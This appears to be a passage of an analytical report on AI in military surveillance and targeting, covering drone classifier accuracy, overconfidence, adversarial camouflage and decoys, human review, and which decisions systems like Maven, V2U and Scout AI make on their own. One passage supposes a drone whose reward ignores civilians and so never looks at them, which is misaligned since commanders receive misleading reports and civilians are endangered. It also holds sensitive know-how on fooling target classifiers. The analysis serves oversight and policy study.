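Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to figures that the press reported in 2024. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty ground. Maven also had difficulty with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The same review describes a case where Maven did better than an analyst, who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into view as American forces prepared a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

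Networks that identify vehicles in radar images can learn to tell them apart by the ground around them, which helps explain why a change of background matters so much. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports a network that scored 99 per cent on a standard collection of ten military vehicles. A second network, trained on images with the vehicle blanked out and only a thin frame of ground left around it, still scored 73 per cent, when guessing would give 10.

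Shaya repeated the test on a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types. He trained the networks on two simple kinds of terrain and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Correct on familiar terrain | Correct on new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

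The networks did better on new terrain when most of the background was hidden. Shaya also tested a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background slightly more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, although wider training on radar images might be expected to make it rely more on the vehicle.

Accuracy also falls when the radar's downward viewing angle differs from those in the training images. Networks that scored 83 to 89 per cent at the training angles averaged 57 per cent when the angle was 15 degrees from the nearest of them, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away.

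Having reference images of only some vehicle types from an angle can be worse than having none from that angle. In one test, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but images of another 10 only from 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified those 10 types 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had no images of any type at the test angle. It mistook about nine in ten of their images for one of the other 30 types. A user would see good results for those 30 types and have little reason to suspect the gap.

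Shift also degrades infrared detectors. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector to find vehicles in thermal images from drones. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and draws accurate boxes around them, and falls when it raises false alarms. The score is not a percentage of correct answers. The detector scored 63.3 on familiar data, 50.8 on an unfamiliar set filmed from a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a set filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

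Retraining with real infrared images from the new settings raised these last two scores to 67.5 and 52.3. Eker and colleagues also generated artificial infrared images from ordinary photographs of the new settings, and these recovered part of the loss. Engineers can therefore restore much of the lost performance between missions if they can get the images. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single Maven algorithm needs up to 10,000 labelled images.

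Software that has never seen military images is much less accurate. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage from a French military site and a Norwegian test area. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without naming the type. The best scored 29.3 on a lenient version of the precision score, and none reached 10 on a stricter version for small objects filmed from the air. Some of the lost points are harmless, since a detector can lose them for drawing a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues still conclude that military detectors need training on military images.

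These are all research models, most trained on far less data than a large armed force could collect, so their scores don't predict how a fielded system would perform. But the change is in the same direction in every study, and the Maven figures suggest that a large budget does not eliminate it.

A loss of accuracy is more dangerous when confidence does not fall with it. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On two sets of ordinary colour images, the gap was about 2 percentage points in clear conditions. Under heavy simulated cloud, it grew to 25 points for networks first trained on everyday photographs and 44 points for those first trained on images of the Earth. The specialised networks did as well as the others in clear conditions but were more overconfident under cloud.

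### Opponents who want the classifier to be wrong

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, lists what a robust system must withstand: changes in the target's pose or shape, effects of the environment, and interference such as jamming. Only the last is caused by someone trying to make the system fail.

Deception can cause either kind of classification error. Decoys and false radio or radar emissions trigger false alerts, while camouflage hides real targets. A few decoys can outweigh a large improvement in the detector. If an adversary placed 20 decoys among its 10 launchers and the sensor could not tell them apart, only one alert in three would be correct, even if engineers had eliminated every false alarm from ordinary vehicles.

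*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measured how camouflage affected a detector that had to tell 15 types of military vehicle apart. Its precision score fell from 86.6 on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was still clearly visible, so the main difficulty was identifying its type. A drone looking down from a distance would also have to find the vehicle.

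Stein and colleagues then used image-editing software to add foliage, netting and a specialised military covering to the training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, and the detector did no worse on uncovered vehicles. Even drawing plain black bars across the pictures raised the score to 62.6, which suggests that part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The editing software was good at foliage and netting but poor at the specialised covering, and the detector improved on that type only after they had tuned the software on 14 pairs of pictures. The remedy works well for camouflage that the designers know about, but an opponent has good reason to use other kinds.

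An adversary that adapts also breaks calibration, even if the network's probabilities were accurate beforehand. Suppose 100 covered lorries use a road, 80 of them civilian and 20 the adversary's. The network correctly gives each one an 80 per cent chance of being civilian, and the drone ignores them. The adversary notices and covers 80 more of its lorries. Now only 80 of the 180 covered lorries, or 44 per cent, are civilian, but the images look the same and the network still gives 80 per cent. The drone continues to ignore them all, which loses an average of 56 points per lorry instead of the predicted 20.

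Engineers can correct the probability to 44 per cent once they discover the change, but the drone's rule at that level is to follow, so it would begin following civilian lorries that it previously left alone. The adversary can then take the covers off again, because each correction reflects only its last tactic. A radar crew can similarly exploit a planner that treats the radar's past silence as evidence, by staying silent for long enough.

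Records of past weather are a fair guide to how often a network will face bad weather, because the weather doesn't depend on how well the network performs. An opponent who finds a weakness, however, will exploit it as often as possible. The network's average accuracy over many test conditions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the conditions an opponent picks.

### Declining to answer

One remedy is to let the system abstain when it is unsure. This is difficult for the drone's own movements, because the aircraft has to do something. If it doesn't classify a vehicle and keeps scanning, it has in effect treated the vehicle as harmless, and the penalty is 100 points if the vehicle is not harmless. Abstention is more useful for reports. The drone can send a picture and a position without a label, so that people with weapons don't mistake a guess for a confirmed identification.

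The usual safeguard against misidentification is to withhold every answer whose confidence score is below a threshold, but this fails when it is most needed. Under the heaviest cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, the networks' confidence scores were too high to trigger abstention, so the networks still gave an answer for nearly every image. On average, only 15 per cent of those answers were correct.

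Lehmann and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a fixed number to make its probabilities less extreme, did not fix the problem because engineers choose that number using familiar images. Combining several networks did not fix it either. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it in clear conditions, so it would be a poor choice for a drone that mostly flies in good weather.

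Shaya suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The system always records the angle from which it takes an image, so it can compare that angle with the closest one among the library images of each candidate vehicle and defer to an analyst if the gap is large. This check takes little computation and would have caught the missing vehicle types in his experiment. It covers only the viewing angle, but planners could write similar rules for terrain, season or cloud.

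### Other sensors and novelty alarms

A second sensor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example of 1,000 vehicles with 10 adversaries, the drone might act only when a camera and an infrared sensor both raise an alert. If each sensor has the same error rates as before and their errors are independent, about 77 per cent of the joint alerts are correct, up from 15 per cent with one sensor. The drone also misses more adversaries, because the chance of detecting each one falls from 90 per cent to 81 per cent.

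The improvement shrinks quickly when the sensors make the same errors. If half of the harmless vehicles that fool the camera also fool the infrared sensor, only about 25 per cent of the joint alerts are correct. Infrared can reveal an engine under netting that a camera misses, but a decoy with a heater inside might deceive both. The heat-masking cloaks already in use in Ukraine are meant to defeat infrared sensors. Distribution shift also affects the second sensor, as the infrared results show. The combination needs its own tests, in which opponents try to fool both sensors at once.

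Another approach is to detect inputs that differ from the training data and distrust the answers to them. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. Their alarm flags an image when its list is unusually far from every training image's list.

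The alarm flagged every photograph of a household object and every picture of pure noise, but it was much less useful for vehicles. For one network, it flagged 92 per cent of the clean simulated images as unfamiliar, yet the network named 91 per cent of them correctly. On real images taken from familiar angles, the same network correctly identified 85 per cent of the unflagged images and 69 per cent of the flagged ones. Flagged images were therefore more likely to be misidentified, but the alarm missed many errors.

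The clearest example is the test at a steeper angle, though it had only 114 images. The alarm flagged 88 per cent of them as unfamiliar for one network, which was right 26 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent for another, which was right 81 per cent of the time. Because the less accurate network set off fewer alarms, an operator who saw only the alarms would have trusted the wrong one. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error. It can still be a good reason to collect and label more images before the next flight.

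### Asking a person

While the link works, the drone can send the picture to an analyst, which adds a third option to the cost table. Suppose that asking the analyst costs 20 points in time and radio exposure, that the analyst is always right, and that there are no friendly vehicles. Asking then has the lowest expected cost when the chance that the vehicle is civilian is between about 27 and 80 per cent. Outside that range, the drone should act on its own. If the analyst is right only 85 per cent of the time for both kinds of vehicle, the range narrows to between about 44 and 68 per cent.

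People and software can do better together than either does alone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports one such test, which an official cited in connection with Scarlet Dragon, an American military exercise. The AI alone achieved 44 per cent precision, and human analysts alone achieved about 85 per cent. When the AI pointed out where to look and analysts checked the results, precision exceeded 95 per cent. This is one official's account of one test, but it fits the base-rate arithmetic, because the detector's main weakness is false alarms and a person can remove them.

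The advantage depends on analysts having time to check the machine's output and being willing to overrule it. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before its developers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The higher rate is one target every 17 seconds, day and night. Manson told the outlet that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

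Overconfidence also affects which cases reach the analyst. The Air Force program that was 90 per cent confident and 25 per cent correct would have fallen outside the range in which the drone refers cases to an analyst, so a person would never have seen its worst mistakes. An armed force can reduce this danger by also sending analysts a random sample of the confident identifications. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time would get three or fewer of ten sampled identifications right only about once in 100,000 samples, so a failure on that scale would be obvious within a day. These checks require a working link and an analyst who can establish the truth, so they cannot be done for an aircraft that loses contact until it regains the link or lands.

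## What present systems decide on their own

The harm a wrong identification can do depends on which decisions people have handed to the machine. Manufacturers call a drone "autonomous" whether it steers itself to a point on a map or picks what to attack, so the word doesn't show which decisions those are. A fair comparison has to establish, for each system, whether a person or the machine chose the area and the sensor setting, made the identification, and decided the next step.

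The evidence varies in quality. Most of it comes from manufacturers, who choose which test runs to film for customers. Armed forces also choose what to publish about their trials, although they have less commercial incentive to exaggerate. Captured wreckage is harder to misrepresent, but it shows what a drone was capable of, and the drone may not have used all of those capabilities.

### Two early American trials

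On 15 December 2020, a program called ARTUµ flew on a U-2, a crewed American spy plane, from Beale Air Force Base in California. The US Air Force's *AI Copilot* describes the flight as a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ had to find enemy launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft. Both jobs needed the same radar, and the program decided which job would use it. Its developers had trained it on more than half a million simulated runs.

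In The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020), Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said the pilot could not override that decision. So a human was aboard but out of the loop for that one choice. Roper compared the design to a breaker box. Engineers gave the program complete control of the radar and switched off its access to other systems.

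Roper also called ARTUµ the "mission commander", but the pilot's description of its role as "very narrow" fits the facts better. People chose the area and the task, and the pilot flew the aircraft, although the Air Force says the program also handled tactical navigation. The opponent was another algorithm in a carefully constructed scenario, so the flight showed that software could allocate the use of a sensor, but not that it could find launchers hidden by a real crew. The War Zone could not establish which radar was used, since U-2s do not normally carry one built to search for aircraft.

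The laboratory that developed ARTUµ planned to refine it and move it to other aircraft, but there is no public sign that it entered regular service. The Air Force was already running a separate programme, Skyborg, to develop software for drones that would fly beside crewed jets, and it is now buying such drones.

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software for drones that lose contact with their operators. By January 2018, the software was controlling the direction, altitude, speed and sensors of small drones called Tigersharks in flight (DARPA, 2018). Later that year, the agency ran three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and engineers then cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with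 Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft divided up the work, searched, and located targets, including some that were not in the original plan.

In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft flew four runs. Previously, a drone that lost contact with its operator returned to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the drones shared what they had found and changed their plan, which is close to what the imaginary patrol over the hills would have to do. But DARPA (2019) explains that the targets, threats and countermeasures in these runs were virtual, so no drone had to recognise a real launcher under a net. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. The agency reported success but did not state how many targets the drones missed.

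The US Navy took over the software library that year. By the end of 2020, a program built from it had flown an Avenger, a stealthy jet drone, on a mock search for aircraft. DARPA's programme manager had also hoped to end the use of at least one operator per drone, but Steckler found in 2026 that every drone in Ukraine still had at least one.

### Satellites and uncrewed wingmen

A satellite's orbit is largely fixed, but its software can choose where to point it. The clearest public example is a civilian test that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described in July 2025. A small satellite, CogniSAT-6, tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead of it. Software on board checked the picture for cloud and decided within 90 seconds whether to take a detailed image on arrival. This ability is useful but modest, because people had decided what to look for and clouds, unlike some military targets,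 are not disguised. Military operators publish much less about their satellites, so outsiders cannot tell whether any military satellites routinely choose their own targets.

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and Choi and Li had this type of aircraft in mind for their planner. It wants at least 500 in service by 2032 and expects them to give crewed fighters extra reach, weapons and intelligence, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The first ones will do less and will initially fire air-to-air weapons, take tasks from pilots in other aircraft and send back sensor data, FlightGlobal reports.

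Three flights in 2026 give some idea of what the software decides:

- In February, a program called Sidekick controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground gave it commands. This is the account of the aircraft's maker, General Atomics, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.
- In October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, and software on the drone worked out how to carry them out, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.
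- On 26 October, several of the drones flew in formation under Shield AI's Hivemind software and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported this as a first.

In the first two flights, a person gave the order and software turned it into movement. How much the software decided depends on the order. "Turn north and climb" leaves it almost nothing to decide, while "search that valley for radars" leaves it to choose the route and the sensor and to identify what it finds. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated tasks the October drone performed. According to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, Shield AI did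 not specify how many aircraft flew in formation, or which models. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* calls the programme's flight tests "semi-autonomous", which seems right as far as outsiders can judge. The flights are good evidence that the Air Force is delegating the steering, but they don't show how the drones would use their sensors on a surveillance mission.

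### Surveillance drones in NATO exercises

Makers of smaller surveillance drones give more detail about how software handles the video. At a NATO exercise in 2026, the British company Vizgard ran its software with an ANAFI UKR, a small drone made by Parrot. The software followed more than 50 people and vehicles at once and automatically steered the drone away from interceptors, according to Parrot's *Vizgard powering ANAFI UKR with AI*. Operators could still adjust the zoom during tracking. This relieves them of tedious work, but the software ran on a computer worn by a soldier, so it presumably needed a working video link and would not help a drone that had lost contact.

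Another 2026 exercise tested the V-BAT, a surveillance drone from Shield AI, in the Arctic. It took off from a Norwegian coast guard ship, used cameras and radar by day and night, and sent its data directly to multinational headquarters, according to Joint Forces News' *Shield AI V-BAT on NATO HEIMDALL 26 Exercise*. A drone can do all of this without choosing what to look at, so even a highly automated one can leave the important decisions to people.

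The best example of delegated reporting is a Swedish Air Force test that the software company Scaleout described in June 2026. The test used two computers on the ground, one at an air base and one in a laboratory. Engineers degraded the laboratory computer's connection and then cut it, but the computer kept analysing images at full speed and stored its detections. When the link returned, it sent a signal that it was still working, then critical alerts, and only later the routine data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The order followed a fixed rule, so this was automation rather than autonomy. The rule is also sensible for an unreliable link, because the most urgent warnings are sent before hours of telemetry.

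### The V2U in Ukraine

Russia's V2U, better known as an attack drone, also has a reconnaissance version. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, reported in August 2025 that this version had appeared on every part of the front. It lands by parachute after its mission, according to Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025). Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* adds that some versions correct artillery fire.

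A scout that lands can hand over its recordings afterwards, much as reconnaissance aircraft did in the Vietnam War, but a drone that corrects artillery fire has to report within minutes, so it presumably carries a radio. Neither report establishes who chooses the scout's route or what it films. Beskrestnov thought the most important question was how the scouts and the attack drones would work together.

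In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the parts inside captured examples of the attack version (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). They contained a small computer built around an Nvidia module and only one satellite-navigation receiver. The service assumed that the drone navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. If so, the people who load the photographs also determine roughly where it can search. The service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, but an operator could also fly it remotely through a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card.

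Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) reports that by September 2025 Beskrestnov had examined three later drones that had no modem or any other communication channel. Nobody could have redirected or stopped them after launch, which puts the human out of the loop. This doesn't prove that the software identified anything, because a drone that flies to a stored location and dives doesn't need a modem either.

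It is also unclear what the V2U can recognise and what its developers trained it to attack. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, armoured vehicles are fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But both armies move many soldiers in civilian cars, which a camera could hardly distinguish from other civilian cars unless it recorded someone in uniform getting in.

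An attack in May 2025 shows how hard it is to tell afterwards how a target was chosen. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived towards cars and people at a market. The software may have mistaken civilians for soldiers, or its developers may not have asked it to distinguish them. The V2Us that Ukraine described the following month still had modems, so an operator may instead have picked the market. One drone had coloured markings on its wings, which Beskrestnov believed helped the drones recognise each other. If so, the software was at least keeping the group together.

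Operators delegate a narrower decision to the Molniya, another Russian drone. One exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. People who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had directed it to a chosen place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, writing in Salon in September, identifies that place as the petrol station and says the software picked the final aim point. A human had already decided to attack something within a small area, and the drone chose among the objects there.

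Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He thinks Russia uses the V2U to train its recognition software. McAuliffe found no reliable count of drones with AI functions, but reports suggest they are a small share of the millions both sides have used.

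### A Swedish drone that ranked its targets

In a January 2026 test in Sweden, a drone searched an area, selected an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. BAE Systems Bofors built the drone for the ALMA programme, with software from Scaleout. People set the mission and its limits, and a pilot stood by to take over. The drone also relied on a map that a human had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

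According to Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the drone distinguished several types of target during its search and chose among them without a radio link. The company gives more detail in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account of an arctic strike demonstration at −18°C. Tom's Hardware treats that as a separate event, although the two descriptions overlap. The drone in the arctic account worked through these steps:

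1. A neural network finds vehicles in each camera frame and labels them as a missile launcher, a command vehicle or a radar vehicle.
2. The software estimates where each vehicle is.
3. It gives every vehicle a score, using criteria that people set before the flight, and selects the highest.
4. If the selected vehicle disappears, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps looking.
5. If the network detects it again with enough confidence, the drone steers towards it.

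The method for estimating position makes the label more important than it first appears. The drone has no sensor that measures distance. It works out the distance from how large the vehicle looks and how large that type of vehicle is known to be:

*distance = focal length × real length ÷ length in the image*

Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle appears 20 pixels long. If the network labels the vehicle a 12-metre launcher, the software estimates that it is 600 metres away. If it is actually a 6-metre lorry, the true distance is 300 metres. A wrong label therefore also puts a wrong position in the report. A consistency check could catch the error, because the estimated distance would fall by 200 metres for every 100 metres flown towards the vehicle.

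Scaleout says the combined estimates came within one or two metres of the target's true position. It does not publish how often the labels were right, and it says heavy fog was difficult for the network. The work so far consists of demonstrations, and NATO has not placed an order.

In the January test, the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance, and the whole mission took less than 320. An analyst with a working link would have had time to look at the ranked list and approve or reject the first entry. But software corrects the drone's course 30 to 50 times a second, which no person could do. The test therefore supports automating the steering for the sake of speed, but it supports automating the selection only if the link is down.

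### Language models that plan the mission

In a test by Scout AI, a Californian company, a large AI model of the kind that powers chatbots, with more than 100 billion parameters, planned the mission and passed tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones. They flew to an empty truck, and one blew itself up against it. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that no human intervened while this happened.

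Scout AI's descriptions of the test differ in emphasis. In February, Scout AI (2026) said that its software submits the plan to a commander for approval before it starts, and that an operator stays "in the loop for supervision". In this report's terms, the commander was in the loop for the plan and the operator was at most on the loop afterwards. In April, when Scout AI announced that it had raised $100 million, it called the test "fully autonomous".

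How much the drones had to identify depended on the command. Scout AI has demonstrated its system with orders such as one to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield. The person who typed that order had already done most of the identification by giving the type of object, its colour and its position. The software only had to match the description at a known place. It did decide how to coordinate the drones, redirecting the others once one had found the truck. The test did not include the much harder problem of finding a launcher whose crew has hidden it somewhere in a range of hills.

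Scout AI estimated that the system needed at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports such work but warned that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably.

### Which decisions people have handed over

In the table, "both" means people and software shared a decision, usually with people setting the area and software choosing the route. "Unclear" means public sources do not establish who decided.

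| System | Where to go | How to sense | What it is | Whether to follow | Whom to tell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 with ARTUµ, 2020 | Both | Software | Software, in a simulated strike | Unclear | Unclear | Air Force trial |
| CODE, 2018–19 | Both | Software | Software, with virtual targets | Software | Software | DARPA trial |
| CogniSAT-6, 2025 | Fixed orbit | Software | Software, cloud only | Not applicable | Unclear | NASA trial |
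| US uncrewed wingmen, 2026 | Both | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Air Force and makers |
| ANAFI UKR, 2026 | Both | Both | Software | Both | Unclear | Maker's claim |
| V2U attack drone, 2025–26 | Both | Unclear | Probably software | Probably software | Nobody, without a modem | Wreckage |
| Swedish strike drone, 2026 | Both | Unclear | Software | Software, by preset criteria | Fixed rule | Makers' accounts of trials |
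| Scout AI, 2026 | Both | Unclear | Both | Software, under an approved plan | Software | Maker and press |

People most routinely let software decide how to reach a place they have already chosen. Software also commonly steers towards an object that an operator has selected. McAuliffe describes one Ukrainian module that does this for the last 500 metres of an attack. This is following in a very limited sense, since it lasts seconds and a person chose the object. Abandoning a search to pursue a vehicle for an hour would be a different kind of decision, and the public examples of software doing anything similar are trials.

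Software such as Maven routinely suggests identifications to people. Some drones have acted on their own identifications without a human check, in demonstrations and in an unknown number of combat flights. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed in July 2026 that his country had used a drone in Crimea that chose its targets without a radio link, but Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

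The case for letting software control the sensors is nearly as strong as the case for letting it choose the route, so it is surprising that the U-2 flight remains the clearest military example of software with final control over a sensor. One likely reason is that a cheap drone with a single camera has few settings to choose from. Large surveillance aircraft have many more, but their owners keep the details secret.

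No system in the table chose its own mission. This could be a matter of policy, since a commander has little reason to give up that choice. None of the systems has a published record of how often it was wrong in the field, so it is hard for anyone outside the programmes to judge whether it is a good idea to delegate the decisions these systems already make.

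## Where surveillance turns into choosing targets

Six steps lead from seeing something to striking it. The Swedish strike drone found, labelled and ranked vehicles much as an unarmed scout might, and attacked only in its last step.

| Step | The decision | In the patrol over the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is anything there? | A faint pulse comes from the next valley |
| Identify | What is it? | Probably an air-defence radar |
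| Track | Where is it now? | On a farm road, moving north |
| Nominate | Should it be on the list of proposed targets? | The radar goes on the list with a priority and a suggested weapon |
| Approve | Should anyone attack it? | An officer with the authority to do so accepts the proposal |
| Engage | When and how? | Artillery fires |

Armed forces divide the targeting sequence in different ways. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, gives one common version: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In this version, "target" covers both nomination and approval.

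The sequence can take weeks or minutes. In deliberate targeting, staff identify and locate the target during planning, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting is for targets that emerge during operations, or that staff knew about but had not located. An airfield is usually a deliberate target, and a radar on a lorry is usually a dynamic one.

### What counts as selecting a target

The American definition of an autonomous weapon and the British rule on human involvement both combine selecting a target with attacking it. Selection is the step at which one particular vehicle, building or person becomes the thing to attack. The two steps are combined because, if detection or engagement alone were enough, autonomous weapons would include every radar with an alarm and any guided missile that steers itself to a point the pilot chose.

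"Select" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Under the American directive, an operator who picks from a machine's suggestions has selected the target. UK doctrine describes targeting as a command process that "identifies, selects and prioritises targets", and much of that process happens long before anyone fires.

Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in an area, software presents 12 of them as possible launchers, and an officer approves attacks on 8. The officer makes the final choice and can stop any of the attacks, but the software has already excluded 988 vehicles and the officer rejects only 4. The officer cannot choose a launcher that the software left out, and may have no way to notice a lorry that it wrongly included. A system used only for surveillance can therefore determine most of the outcome without selecting targets in the directive's sense. How much it determines depends on what the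 officer knows from other sources.

### Four cases at the boundary

An unarmed drone can supply a track that goes automatically to artillery. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example in which a ground radar detects a suspected tank. The network alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon in the area. The example does not specify who orders the weapon to fire, but POST describes the network as support for human decisions, so presumably a person does. If the guns fired at every confirmed track, the drone, network and guns would together select and engage targets, although none of them would be an autonomous weapon by itself. Having a person order the fire changes this only if that person can check the track, which a gun crew several kilometres away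 cannot do if it receives only coordinates and the word "tank".

Software that ranks suspects from surveillance data is further from the weapon, but it can affect far more people. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 1,000 of them fighters, and a program scores each person on data such as phone records. With a strict cut-off, it flags 80 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 1,790 names, of which 45 per cent are correct. If commanders lower the cut-off to get more names, the program might flag 95 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of everyone else. The list grows to 5,900 names, of which 16 per cent are correct. The change adds 150 fighters and 3,960 civilians. A person chose the cut-off, but probably didn't consider any of those civilians individually. Mistakes are also harder to catch than with vehicles, because an analyst usually can't tell from a picture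 whether somebody is a fighter.

Press reports have described Lavender, an Israeli system, as scoring people in roughly this way. Cole and Wilkinson recount that Amnesty International and an independent United Nations commission, among others, accuse Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, in part through its reported use of Lavender. Israel denies the allegations. Outsiders can't separate the software's errors from the effects of the rules people set for using it without records of which names the software flagged, which ones people rejected and how many bystanders' deaths commanders were prepared to accept.

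A scout drone that carries a warhead can be hard to classify. Ukraine's Saker Scout recognises and attacks preset categories of military targets, according to *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news article from May 2026. People choose the category, and the drone can choose the individual vehicle. If it does so without an operator's approval, it is an autonomous weapon, even if it spends most of its flight on surveillance. If an operator approves each attack, it is semi-autonomous. The difference may be one software setting, so an inspector can't always tell from the hardware which kind it is. According to the same article, it is also unclear whether operators of Russia's Lancet take part in the final decision.

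A drone can influence which targets are struck by choosing what not to look at, although people would not normally call this target selection. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* gives examples in which AI continually reassigns drones and software filters out "noise" before staff see the data. Suppose a drone finds a launcher beside a farmhouse, and its reward counts launchers but not the people near them. Looking at the farmhouse would not improve its score, so the drone flies on to the next valley. The officer who considers the strike receives a report that mentions no civilians, because the drone never looked for any. This problem needs more attention than it gets, and there is a simple partial remedy. The drone could attach a record of what it observed, when, and for how long, and commanders could reject any proposed target whose surroundings had not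 been observed recently.

### The software that assembles the list

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior US officials cited in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Before the attack, Maven cut much of the work of preparing a list of proposed targets from hours to several minutes.

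Accounts differ on how close the software came to selecting targets. Maven worked with Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be describing the same output, because once somebody has sorted points of interest by priority and matched them to weapons, they are effectively target nominations.

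Other countries have comparable software. Tollast and colleagues describe Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of targets, which Israel "banks" before a conflict. Ukraine's DELTA has a module for planning and directing fire. According to POST, the Ukrainian government reported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day with DELTA's support in 2025. That figure does not show how many mistakes were made.

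Much of the surveillance data used to choose targets is old. By some accounts, US forces carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours, and Tollast and colleagues attribute that pace to decades of accumulated data. An observation can therefore contribute to a strike years after a sensor recorded it, and what it showed may have changed by then.

### The American doctrine of April 2026

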